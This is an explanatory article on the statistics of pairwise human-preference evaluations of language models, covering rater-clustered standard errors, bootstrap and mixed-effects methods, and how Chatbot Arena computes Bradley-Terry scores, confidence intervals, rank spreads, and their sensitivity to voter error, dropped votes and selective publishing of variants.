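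This method remains valid with few raters, which is why *Update on the transfusion in gastrointestinal bleeding (TRIGGER) trial*, the analysis plan for a medical trial with only six centres, uses averages for each centre. But the test can have very little power. With three raters, the average has to be at least 4.3 standard errors from 50% for the result to be significant. Personal win rates of 56%, 60% and 64% would just be enough, while 50%, 60% and 70% would fall far short.

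The t-test is less suitable when some raters cast very few votes, because it gives a rater with three votes as much weight as one with 300. It also fails to account for variation between prompts if all raters judge the same ones. Their averages then depend on the same sample of prompts, so the interval is too narrow for a conclusion about new prompts. A team can avoid both problems by giving each rater an equal number of prompts that nobody else judges, which also fits with collecting one vote per prompt.

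### Rater-clustered standard errors

When workloads differ, the team can keep the ordinary win rate, which weights every vote equally, and correct only its standard error. For each rater, the team subtracts the overall win rate from every vote and squares the sum of the results. It then adds these squares across raters, takes the square root and divides by the total number of votes. If a rater's votes lean consistently towards one model, the differences from the overall win rate add up instead of cancelling, which makes the standard error larger.

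This correction is unreliable with few raters. It slightly underestimates the standard error, and the usual cutoff of 1.96 ignores how uncertain that estimate is. If workloads are equal and raters' win rates are normally distributed, the false positive rates at a nominal 5% are:

| Raters | False positives with the 1.96 cutoff | Cutoff for a t-test on rater averages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 4.30 |
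| 7 | 12% | 2.45 |
| 20 | 7% | 2.09 |
| 40 | 6% | 2.02 |

When raters have equal workloads, multiplying the standard error by √(R/(R − 1)) and using the t-test's cutoff fixes the problem of too many false positives. Very uneven workloads can still cause too many, because a few raters then supply most of the information.

Medical researchers often overlook this. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* assumed that an analysis of individual patients' data needs a correction for small numbers of clusters if the trial has fewer than 40. Of the 99 trials it classified, 50 had fewer than 40 clusters and reported no suitable correction, and another 14 didn't report accounting for clusters at all.

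### Resampling raters and prompts

If several raters judge the same prompts, votes are correlated within prompts as well as within raters. A two-way bootstrap accounts for both:

1. Draw as many raters as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw prompts in the same way.
3. Keep the votes that the drawn raters cast on the drawn prompts, repeating a vote if its rater or prompt was drawn more than once, and calculate the win rate.
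4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling only prompts can lead to very different conclusions about significance than resampling raters. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* compared three pairs of models on six questions, such as which story was more engaging, giving 18 results. Ten were significant when the story pairs were resampled, but only five were when the raters were resampled.

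The bootstrap also understates uncertainty when there are few raters. With three raters, one resample in nine consists of the same person three times, and no resample can include a preference that none of the three has. The bootstrap overstates uncertainty when raters and prompts have few votes each, because it counts the random variation in single votes more than once. If every vote has its own rater and its own prompt, the two-way bootstrap makes the variance about three times too large. When raters share no prompts, resampling only the raters is enough.

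### Mixed-effects logistic regression

A mixed-effects logistic regression models the log-odds of a vote for B as the sum of an overall preference, a rater effect and a prompt effect. It assumes that the rater and prompt effects are each normally distributed and estimates how widely they vary. The test is whether the overall preference differs from zero, which corresponds to a 50% win rate.

The method can handle unequal workloads and partly shared prompts, and it can include other influences, such as answer length. It also estimates how much of the variation comes from raters, which helps in planning the next study. The team has to code votes by model, because if votes are coded as left or right, the overall preference measures position bias instead.

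In the short-story study, GPT-5 won 60% of 140 votes against GPT-4o on overall preference when it chose how long to reason. This statistical model gave a 95% interval of 43.4% to 77.5% for GPT-5's win rate. Treating the votes as independent would give an interval of about 52% to 68% and make the lead look significant.

With few raters, the data contain little information about how much people differ. Six of the study's 18 fits estimated the variation between story pairs as exactly zero, more likely because the sample was small than because the pairs didn't differ at all. *PLURAL* (2026), which tested a model trained on values from different countries, has a similar weakness. Its regression, which allowed for variation between participants, questions and countries, estimated that the trained model had a 66% chance of being preferred to the untrained version. But the participants came from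 only three countries, too few to estimate how much preferences vary between countries.

The regression also assumes that, on the log-odds scale, votes are equally correlated within every rater. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) discusses this assumption for benchmark questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. If some groups are much more strongly correlated than others, a mixed model averages over those differences, while clustered standard errors estimate the variance directly from the data. A team with many raters can run both analyses. A large difference between the two standard errors suggests that the regression's assumptions don't fit.

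## How Chatbot Arena-style systems compute confidence intervals

Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, has far more raters than a typical paid study. Each visitor reads answers from two models and picks one or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Each prompt usually gets a single vote. When Chiang and colleagues described the system in 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes. The site was later renamed LMArena and then Arena, and on 22 November 2026 its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

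Those 427 models form almost 91,000 pairs, so each pair has about 100 votes on average. That is enough to detect a win rate of 64%, but not one of 55%. Arena therefore fits one score per model to all the votes and computes a confidence interval for each score.

### From votes to scores

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one language model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If β is a model's score, then

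P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_B − β_A)))

The difference β_B − β_A is the log-odds of a vote for B, so equal scores give B a 50% chance of the vote. If there are only two models, and B gets 28 votes to A's 22, the best estimate of the difference is ln(28/22), or 0.24.

With many models, logistic regression is used to estimate the models' scores. Each vote becomes a row of data with 1 in the column for one model, −1 in the column for its opponent and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is whether the model marked 1 won, and the fitted scores are the ones that make the observed votes most probable. Adding the same number to every score does not change the predictions, so the analyst has to fix a reference point, for example by setting one model's score to zero.

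Leaderboards convert these scores to the scale of the Elo system, which rates chess players. On that scale, a gap of D points means a win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and one unit of β is about 174 points. The 28 to 22 split corresponds to a gap of 42 points, a 55% win rate to 35 points, and a 53% win rate to 21 points. In the running example, raters who pick the worse answer 20% of the time therefore shrink a 35-point gap to 21 points, and leaderboard scores already include this effect.

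### Why Arena stopped using Elo updates

Early versions of the leaderboard also used Elo's way of calculating scores, which updates both models after every vote:

new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the predicted win probability, and K sets the size of each step.

The final Elo scores depend on the order of the votes. Suppose two models start level, K is 32, and each wins one vote. The winner of the first vote gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. The second vote is then a mild upset, so it moves both scores by 17.5 points. The model that won last finishes 3 points ahead, although the votes are tied.

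This method gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because their strength changes over time. A language model usually stays the same from one vote to the next, so giving old votes less weight only loses information. With K = 16 and two equally good models, a vote's influence on the gap between their ratings halves after about 15 more votes comparing them. The gap fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 53 points, no matter how many votes the site collects.

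In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the order of votes affects Elo scores. They simulated 1,000 votes between two models, shuffled them into different orders and recalculated the scores each time. When one model won at least 60% of votes, the scores were stable. When the win rate was close to 50%, scores from a single order could put the weaker model ahead, especially with a large K. Averaging over 100 or more orders made the scores stable.

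In another simulation, model B beat model C 51% of the time and lost to model A 75% of the time. Averaged over 100 match orders, Elo ratings put C 19 points ahead of B with K = 1, but B 8 points ahead of C with K = 16. The choice of K in Elo updates can therefore change the ranking.

Averaging over vote orders doesn't remove the chance variation in the votes. If B's true win rate is 51%, it loses most of 1,000 votes about 25% of the time, and shuffling those votes can't correct the result. A Bradley-Terry fit also has this sampling error, but it gives the same scores in any order and has no K-factor to choose. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry because it is better suited to statistical estimation.

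### The bootstrap

The bootstrap works here much as it does for raters and prompts, except that it resamples single votes. Each round draws as many votes as the original dataset contains, with replacement, and refits the Bradley-Terry model to them. The percentile interval is the middle 95% of a model's scores over all rounds. The pivot interval reflects that range around the original estimate. For example, a model might score 1,500 and have a percentile interval of 1,492 to 1,510. The top of that interval is 10 points above the original score, so the pivot method assumes that the original score may be 10 points above the true one. By the same reasoning, the original may be 8 points too low, so the pivot interval runs from 1,490 to 1,508.

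The main drawback of refitting the model many times is computing time. *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica* (Ustalov, 2024) reports that a single Bradley-Terry fit to 1.7 million Arena comparisons took about 52 seconds with existing benchmark code. A thousand refits at that speed would take more than 14 hours. Ustalov's own program took 1.2 seconds per fit, or about 20 minutes for a thousand.

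### The sandwich estimator

The sandwich estimator calculates the interval from a formula, after a single fit:

1. For every vote, calculate the predicted win probability p from the fitted scores.
2. Add up p(1 − p) over the votes. This measures how strongly the data determine the scores. With many models it is a matrix, A, with a row and a column for each score.
3. Add up the squared differences between the actual results and the predictions. This gives a second matrix, B, which measures how much the votes really vary around the fit.
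4. Calculate the variance as A⁻¹BA⁻¹. The square root of a model's entry on the diagonal is its standard error, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

The name comes from step 4, where B sits between two copies of A⁻¹.

For the 28–22 split, A is 50 × 0.56 × 0.44, or 12.3, and B has the same value. The variance is therefore 1/12.3, and the standard error is 0.285, or about 49 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −55 to 139 points, which corresponds to win rates of 42% to 69%, nearly the same as the 42% to 70% from the standard binomial calculation.

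A and B are nearly equal in large datasets if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and every vote has the same weight. Ordinary regression standard errors rely on this equality and use A⁻¹ alone. The sandwich formula doesn't rely on it, so in large samples it remains valid when the model is only approximately right.

The sandwich interval measures how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting scores, but those scores may not reproduce the win rate of any particular pair. For example, if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of scores can predict all three results. The interval does not measure how well the scores fit the win rates.

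### How the two methods compared

Chiang and colleagues tested the bootstrap and sandwich methods by replaying 213,576 votes from Chatbot Arena. The intervals were often indistinguishable by eye. The researchers chose the sandwich method because its intervals were wider but more stable than the bootstrap ones with few votes, and slightly narrower with many. The replay couldn't show whether either method's intervals contained the true scores, which are unknown. The researchers compared the intervals with scores fitted to the full dataset instead, and they note that this is less meaningful than a simulation.

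They therefore also generated artificial votes from known scores. The sandwich and bootstrap intervals had nearly identical widths, and both contained the true scores about as often as they should. In a related test with 20 trials per setting, this held regardless of the number of models, although adding models made the intervals wider.

These results are good evidence that the calculations work when their assumptions hold. The simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so they didn't test the sandwich method's main advantage. The simulated scores in the main test lay between 0 and 1, so no two models could be more than 174 points apart, and the gaps on the real leaderboard are much larger than that.

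Accounts differ on when the site adopted the sandwich method. The 2024 paper reports that this method had been chosen, but according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 2025. It then switched to a closed-form sandwich calculation, after a check found that the two methods gave very similar intervals.

### Weights, ties and style

Some pairs of models are compared far more often than others, because new models have had little time to collect votes and retired ones no longer receive any. Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears, to make a model's score reflect all its opponents equally.

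Weighting votes so that each rival counts equally makes the scores less precise. Suppose a model has 900 votes against one rival and 100 against another, and all three are equally good. Each of the 100 votes then needs nine times the weight of each of the 900, and the 1,000 votes give the precision of only 360 equally weighted votes. The ordinary regression formula would treat the extra weight as real votes and give the precision of 1,800, but the sandwich formula gives the correct 360. Arena reports that its intervals widened when it introduced this weighting.

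The basic Bradley-Terry model allows only a win or a loss, so ties need separate treatment. A common solution is to count a tie as half a win for each model, which would shrink the rating gaps compared with leaving ties out. Arena's figures are consistent with this method. In November 2026, the top model on Arena's main text leaderboard was 249 points above one of Meta's older Llama 3 models, and the gap was 356 points in the version Arena publishes without ties.

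If the main leaderboard does count a tie as half a win for each model, its rating gaps understate the better model's share of decisive votes. A 20-point rating gap means the better model's average score per vote is 52.9%, with ties included. If a quarter of votes are ties, as for many of the leading models, it wins 53.8% of the decisive votes.

Leaving out ties hardly changes how well the leaderboard separates models, because the confidence intervals widen along with the gaps between scores. For example, the top model led the fourth-placed model by 19 points with ties and 24 without, while the top model's interval widened from ±10 to ±13.

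Arena adjusts for style by adding features of the answers to the regression. The open-source package that LMArena released for its leaderboards supports this. With answer length as the only feature, the log-odds of a vote for B become

β_B − β_A + γ × (length of B's answer − length of A's answer)

where γ measures how strongly voters favour length. A coefficient of 0.25, the value Zhao and colleagues cite for Chatbot Arena, is worth 43 points per unit of length. The adjusted scores estimate which model voters would prefer if the answers had the same style. They are less precise if one model's answers are always longer, because the regression then has little evidence to separate length from quality.

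In August 2025, Arena went back to unadjusted scores as the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

Arena had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May 2026 it began counting the votes from these comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

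### Turning points into votes

The formula from the earlier sections also gives the number of votes needed to detect a gap in points. The first step is to convert the gap to a win rate. The table assumes 80% power, a 5% significance level and independent, decisive votes:

| Gap in points | Win rate | Votes in a direct match | Votes per model, if they meet only well-measured rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
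| 5 | 50.7% | 37,900 | 75,800 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,480 | 18,960 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,370 | 4,750 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 384 | 768 |

When two similar models are compared directly in n decisive votes, the 95% interval for the gap between them is about ±681/√n points. With 10,000 decisive votes, that is about ±7 points. With the 1,000 votes that Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires before listing a model, it is about ±22 points, even if every vote is decisive.

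The last column applies to models that are never compared directly. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 votes against C, and all three are about equally good. The regression estimates the gap between A and B by adding the gap from A to C and the gap from C to B. Each of those two gaps has an interval of about ±22 points, so their sum has an interval of about ±30. Comparing A and B directly would give the same precision with 500 votes, a quarter of the 2,000 used here.

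The same ratio holds if A and B are compared with many other models whose scores are already precise. Detecting a 20-point gap then takes about 4,750 votes for each model, or 9,500 in total, compared with 2,370 in a direct match. A direct match is therefore more efficient for a team that only wants to choose between A and B, but the indirect votes also help compare A and B with every other model on the leaderboard.

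Votes against retired models help in the same way. Arena leaves these models off the leaderboard but keeps their votes in the calculation, because those votes still help estimate their opponents' strength. All of this relies on a model's strength carrying over from one opponent to another.

### A check against the leaderboard

Arena's leaderboard without ties makes it possible to check the rule of ±681/√n against published intervals. The table shows a selection of models from November 2026:

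| Decisive votes | Calculated interval | Published interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,974 | ±12.5 | ±13 |
| 9,949 | ±6.8 | ±8 |
| 30,033 | ±3.9 | ±5 |
| 64,350 | ±2.7 | ±4 |
| 99,520 | ±2.2 | ±4 |
| 103,844 (Llama 3 model) | ±2.1 | ±6 |

The rule works well for models with few votes but is too optimistic for those with many. The Llama 3 model's interval of ±6 points is as wide as about 13,000 votes would give in a direct match between equally strong models.

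Several causes probably contribute. The rule assumes evenly matched models, but a vote gives less information when the result is predictable. If one model wins 90% of the time, a vote gives only 36% as much information as a vote between equals. The rule also ignores uncertainty in the rivals' scores, which matters more when the model itself has many votes. Weighting probably has a large effect on older models, whose votes mostly compare them with rivals of their time. The published figures don't show how much each cause contributes.

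For a model with about 10,000 decisive votes, ±681/√n gives about ±6.8 points, but Arena's published intervals are usually ±8 or ±9. A team planning its own leaderboard should therefore treat the formula as a lower limit.

### From intervals to ranks

Arena lists models in order of score and gives each one a rank spread, the range of ranks that the intervals allow. Arena defines a model's best rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. These were the top four on the main text leaderboard in mid-November 2026:

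| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

The votes don't establish which of the two Gemini models is better. If the errors in their scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −7 to 15 points. Detecting a true gap of 4 points in a direct match would take about 59,000 decisive votes.

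Ranks are even less certain further down, where scores are closer together. Only 12 points separate rank 20 from rank 40. A new model in 24th place, with 3,995 votes and an interval of ±10 points, has a rank spread of 9 to 50. The model in 21st place has 132,181 votes and an interval of ±3 points, but its spread still runs from 13 to 31.

Many readers treat two models as different only if their intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than a 5% test of the difference. Suppose two models have independent 95% intervals of ±5 points. The intervals separate only when the gap between the scores exceeds 10 points. But errors in the two scores partly cancel on average, so the 95% interval for the difference is ±7.1 points. A gap of 8 points is therefore significant at the 5% level even though the intervals overlap.

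If two models are equally good and their intervals are independent and equally wide, the intervals fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time. If one interval is twice as wide as the other, this rises to about 0.9%. To reach 80% power, a team that requires non-overlapping intervals needs about two-thirds more votes than one that tests the difference between the models directly.

Comparing rank spreads can be stricter still. Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 count as tied because both spreads include 3, even though their confidence intervals, 1,517 to 1,527 and 1,501 to 1,513, don't overlap. If the two scores are independent, a gap this large between equal models would occur about once in 6,000 comparisons. The spreads overlap because either model could be third, though not both at once. Argon would be third if Carbon and Muse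 Wonder were both ahead of it, and Opus 5.5 would be third if only the two Gemini models were ahead of it.

An interval for the difference between two models' scores is a better way to compare them. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance, and the sandwich matrix contains all three. The covariance matters because the regression estimates the scores together. For example, if one model's score is fixed at zero, chance variation in that model's votes moves all the other scores in the same direction. This shared error cancels when two of those other models are compared.

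A ranking involves many comparisons at once, and even if the method worked perfectly, about 21 of 427 separate 95% intervals would miss the true score. Chiang and colleagues therefore based their ranks on simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing all the true scores. They then counted how many models were clearly above each one, as Arena now does for the best rank. This gives a 95% chance that no model is ranked below its true position.

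Simultaneous intervals are much wider than separate ones. Chiang and colleagues used a joint region based on the chi-square distribution, which with 50 models extends about 8.1 standard errors on either side of each score, compared with 1.96 for a separate interval. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among the 50 models would also limit the error rate for the whole ranking to 5%, with intervals extending only 3.3 standard errors on either side. The intervals on the 2026 leaderboard are far too narrow to be simultaneous, so the 2024 guarantee doesn't apply to its rank spreads.

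### Choosing which models meet

A site can also reduce uncertainty by choosing which pairs to show. Chiang and colleagues proposed picking each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the interval for its win rate. If σ² is the estimated variance for the pair and n is its number of votes, that reduction is proportional to

σ/√n − σ/√(n + 1)

The sampling rule favours model pairs with few votes and uncertain results. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear as one with 400.

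They tested the rule on votes simulated from scores that they had fitted to the 213,576 real ones:

| Goal | Random pairs | Adaptive pairs | Extra votes with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair's win rate, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 54% |
| Model scores, to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

The large reduction in votes applies to the table of win rates, where each pair has its own entry and a rarely shown pair stays uncertain until it gets more votes. A score combines votes from all of a model's matches, so the choice of the next pair matters less. The score test also used a coarse precision of 0.3, or about 52 points, while the top ten models on the 2026 leaderboard lie within 30 points of one another. The reduction could be different at a precision of 5 points.

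Arena's published policy has since moved away from choosing pairs mainly by their uncertainty. LMArena's earlier *Leaderboard Policy* showed models more often if they had a high score or a wide interval. The April 2026 policy typically gives every public model the same chance of appearing, with increases for new or leading models. Extra votes for leading models make scores more precise at the top of the leaderboard, where small gaps attract the most attention. But the regression gives less weight to votes from pairs that appear often, so concentrating votes on a few pairs improves the scores less than expected from the vote counts.

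## What those confidence intervals leave out

The ±5 in a score of 1,522 ± 5 on Arena's leaderboard shows how much the score would vary if the site independently collected the same number of votes again from the same stream of visitors, prompts and matches. More votes narrow that interval, but they don't remove errors that would recur in every repetition, such as voters' mistakes or a biased choice of which model to publish. The interval is also too narrow if votes depend on one another.

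### How voter errors change the gaps

Suppose B would lead A by 20 points if voters made no errors, but real voters pick the worse answer 20% of the time. B's win rate then falls from 52.9% to 51.7%, and the gap shrinks to about 12 points. Detecting the smaller gap in a direct match takes about 6,600 decisive votes instead of 2,370.

The interval is accurate for the 12-point gap. With 10,000 votes, it typically runs from about 5 to 19 points, which excludes the error-free gap of 20. More votes would only narrow it around 12. To recover the error-free gap, a team needs an estimate of the flip rate, for example from experts who judge a sample of the same pairs.

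Large gaps shrink by a greater proportion than small ones. With a constant flip rate of 20%, no model can win more than 80% of votes, so no pair's votes can show a gap of more than 241 points:

| Gap without errors | Win rate without errors | Win rate with 20% flips | Gap in the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52.9% | 51.7% | 12 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 58.4% | 59 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 65.6% | 112 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 74.5% | 187 |

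Rater errors violate the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that score gaps add up. Suppose that without errors A would lead B by 200 points and B would lead C by 200. With errors, the votes imply gaps of 112 between A and B, 112 between B and C, and 187 between A and C. Because the first two gaps add up to 224 rather than 187, no three scores can match all three win rates.

The regression then finds the best-fitting scores, which depend on how often each pair of models meets. A finishes 201 points ahead of C if all three pairs meet equally often, and 224 points ahead if A and C never meet, even though the models and voters are the same. The sandwich estimator measures how much the best-fitting scores would vary with new votes from the same mix of matches, so its interval is centred near 201 in the first case and 224 in the second. With enough votes, the interval excludes both the 187-point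 gap implied by direct votes between A and C and the 400-point gap there would be without voting errors.

Arena's April 2026 policy states that reweighting keeps scores unbiased no matter how often the site shows each model. But reweighting can't supply votes for pairs of models that were never compared, such as a new model and one that Arena retired a year earlier, so the scores can still depend on which models were paired.

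A constant flip rate of 20% is probably too pessimistic for very unequal models. Chiang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo won 81.2% of visitors' votes against Llama 2 13B, so the flip rate in that match was at most about 19%. If voters instead err mostly when the answers are similar in quality, noise shrinks all gaps by roughly the same proportion and the scores still fit well. In that case, with voters wrong 20% of the time on average, a 20-point gap would appear as about 16 points and take about 3,600 votes to detect.

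### Visitors who vote many times

The bootstrap and the standard sandwich calculation both treat 200 votes from one visitor like single votes from 200 people. The roughly 90,000 visitors in Chiang and colleagues' 2024 data cast fewer than three votes each on average, but a small group of them could have cast many more.

Random pairing limits the correlation caused by visitors who vote many times. If 100 models appear equally often, a visitor who casts 50 votes judges each model about once, so their taste for one model's style adds little correlation among the votes on that model.

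The protection is weaker for models that appear often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, found that some models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's matches. A visitor who cast 50 votes on such a day would judge the same model about 17 times. If every visitor did this, and personal win rates for the model varied by 8 percentage points as in the earlier example, the design effect would be about 1.4 and the correct interval would be about 19% wider.

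A visitor's general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, affect their votes on many models. Clustering by voter may therefore matter more for the length coefficient in a style-adjusted leaderboard, which draws on all of those votes, than for any one model's score.

To test whether Arena's votes are dependent, Lee clustered them by prompt, which allows votes on the same prompt to be correlated. Clustering left the variance almost unchanged, with a median ratio of 1.000 and a 99th percentile below 1.001. Lee concludes that small margins, not dependent votes, explain why comparisons fail to detect differences.

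This result was almost inevitable because, within each pair of models, more than 99.9% of the prompts had a single vote, and only one prompt had two. A cluster with one vote contains no correlation to measure. If a visitor writes ten prompts and votes on each, clustering by prompt puts those votes in ten separate clusters, while clustering by voter would put them in one. Lee's check therefore rules out a problem with repeated prompts but provides no evidence about repeated voters.

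Lee also calculates how correlation between votes would affect the number needed to detect a 55% win rate with 90% power. A correlation of 0.0001 raises the number from 1,051 to 1,174, and with a correlation of 0.001 no number of votes is enough. Lee treats all votes as one cluster here, as if a single person had cast them. If each visitor instead cast ten votes, a correlation of 0.001 would raise the number only to about 1,060.

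An analyst can correct for repeated voters by clustering the standard errors by voter or by resampling voters with all their votes, but both methods need an identifier for each voter. The basic example that LMArena published with its ranking package loads only the names of the two models and the winner, so it can't make this correction. Another example in the package analyses voter patterns, but it uses a different dataset, PRISM. Arena's changelog for May to October 2026 describes corrections for position and company bias but none for repeated voters. Arena probably still calculates the leaderboard's intervals as if votes were independent.

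### Estimating each voter's reliability

Some rating methods, such as am-ELO (2025), estimate how reliable each voter is along with the models' scores. A simple version multiplies the score difference by a reliability r for each voter:

P(voter prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(β_B − β_A)))

A voter with reliability r = 0 chooses at random, and one with a high r nearly always chooses the higher-scoring model. The fit gives more weight to votes from people with a high r.

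The potential gain from knowing voters' error rates depends on how much those rates differ. Suppose half the votes come from people who never err and half from people who click at random. Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 3,140 votes if the analyst pools them all, but 1,570 if the analyst can identify the random clickers and drop their votes. If half the voters instead err 10% of the time and the other half 30%, knowing each voter's exact error rate reduces the number only from 2,181 to about 1,960.

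Most visitors cast too few votes for a good estimate. Suppose a visitor judges three pairs in which 80% of ordinary voters favour the stronger model. An ordinary voter picks the stronger model all three times 51% of the time, and a random clicker does so 12.5% of the time. Three votes are therefore not enough to tell them apart. Close pairs are even less informative, because ordinary votes on them also split almost evenly.

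Reliability estimates can't undo the shrinkage from 20 points to 12 either. Doubling every voter's reliability and halving every score difference gives the same predictions, so the analyst has to assume a scale, for example by setting the average reliability to 1. The analyst can then estimate from the votes which voters are more reliable than others, but not how often the average voter is wrong.

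This model also assigns low reliability to raters with unusual but stable tastes, which biases the result for a team measuring what people prefer.

### Removing a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change a leaderboard. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

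1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and choose two models with similar scores.
2. Use a linear approximation to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them.
3. Remove the votes that help the leading model most, up to a chosen limit.
4. Refit the model to the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed.

Because of the last step, every reported change is real. The approximation can miss some changes, so a leaderboard that passes the test may still be sensitive.

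In a dataset of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview in first place. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. The researchers also repeated the test with ranks based on bootstrap intervals, in which several models can tie for first. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, added a model to the group tied for first. The table shows the smallest number of removals they found in five datasets of human votes:

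| Dataset | Votes | Removed to change first place by score | Removed to change the group tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

A few votes can matter this much partly because upsets have a large effect on scores. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about nine times as much as a win raises it. The two votes that decided first place were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

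Sampling error is a different problem because random sampling doesn't favor the votes that help one model most. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In the other datasets, the top model stayed first in every trial.

The random deletions also show how close the top two models were. Removing a random 1% of votes typically moves a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error. Since this changed the leader in 23% of trials, the gap must have been only about 7% of its standard error. A fresh sample of votes would then put the other model first about 47% of the time. The two-vote result therefore mainly shows that first place was very uncertain, which a confidence interval for the gap would also have shown.

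The percentage of votes that must be removed to reverse a result is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. In a direct match with 10,000 votes, a lead that is just significant at the 5% level is about 196 votes, so removing 2% of the votes can reverse it. With a million votes, a lead with the same p-value is about 1,960 votes, and removing 0.2% can reverse it. By this measure, the larger study looks ten times as fragile, although the evidence against a tie is equally strong in both.

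Ranks based on intervals are sensitive for a similar reason. Whether a model ties for first depends on whether its interval reaches another model's, and a few votes can decide that when the ends of the two intervals are close. In Search Arena, changing the group tied for first required removing fewer votes than changing the top score did.

If removing a few votes changes a ranking, that does not show that the votes were careless or dishonest. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because of its expert raters and carefully written questions. But it also included only six models, and they found that rankings are more sensitive when scores are close. In professional basketball, where no voter decides who won, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed which team ranked first.

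The method is useful for finding influential votes to review. Deleting those votes wouldn't correct the leaderboard, because the method selects them for their effect on the result, and some people do prefer a weaker model's answer.

Huang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), who replaced 10% of votes with random ones and found that two models moved by up to five ranks. Random votes spread evenly over all models would shrink small gaps by about 10% without changing the expected order. A model is more likely to move five ranks when scores are close together or when the random votes fall mostly on particular models.

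### Publishing the best of several variants

A company can test several versions of a model privately on Arena and release only the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta on the site shortly before the company released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

Even if all the variants are equally good, the highest score will usually be too high. Suppose a company tests ten identical models and collects 1,000 decisive votes on each, against rivals with well-measured scores. Chance gives each score a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The published score is therefore about 17 points too high on average. The next table shows how this bias grows, and how often the published model's 95% interval misses its true score:

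| Equal variants tested | Bias with 1,000 votes each | Bias with 3,000 votes each | Intervals that miss the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5% |
| 5 | 13 | 7 | 12% |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 22% |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 50% |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 72% |

More votes reduce the bias, but the intervals shrink at the same rate, so the same share of them miss the true win rate. With two variants, that share is still 5%, but nearly all the misses make the model look too good.

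Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the intervals overlap and the difference is within the expected noise. Two identical models with intervals this wide would differ by at least 17 points about 27% of the time. But the objection still stands, because a company benefits from this noise when it publishes the higher score.

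The researchers also submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. A gap that large would occur only about 3% of the time between equal models, so part of it probably reflected a real difference. Using tests to choose the better version is legitimate in that case, and Arena defends private testing as a way for developers to find their best models.

Both effects usually occur together. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The winner's measured score will be about 35 points above the average variant's true score. About 27 of those points are a real improvement, and the other 8 are luck.

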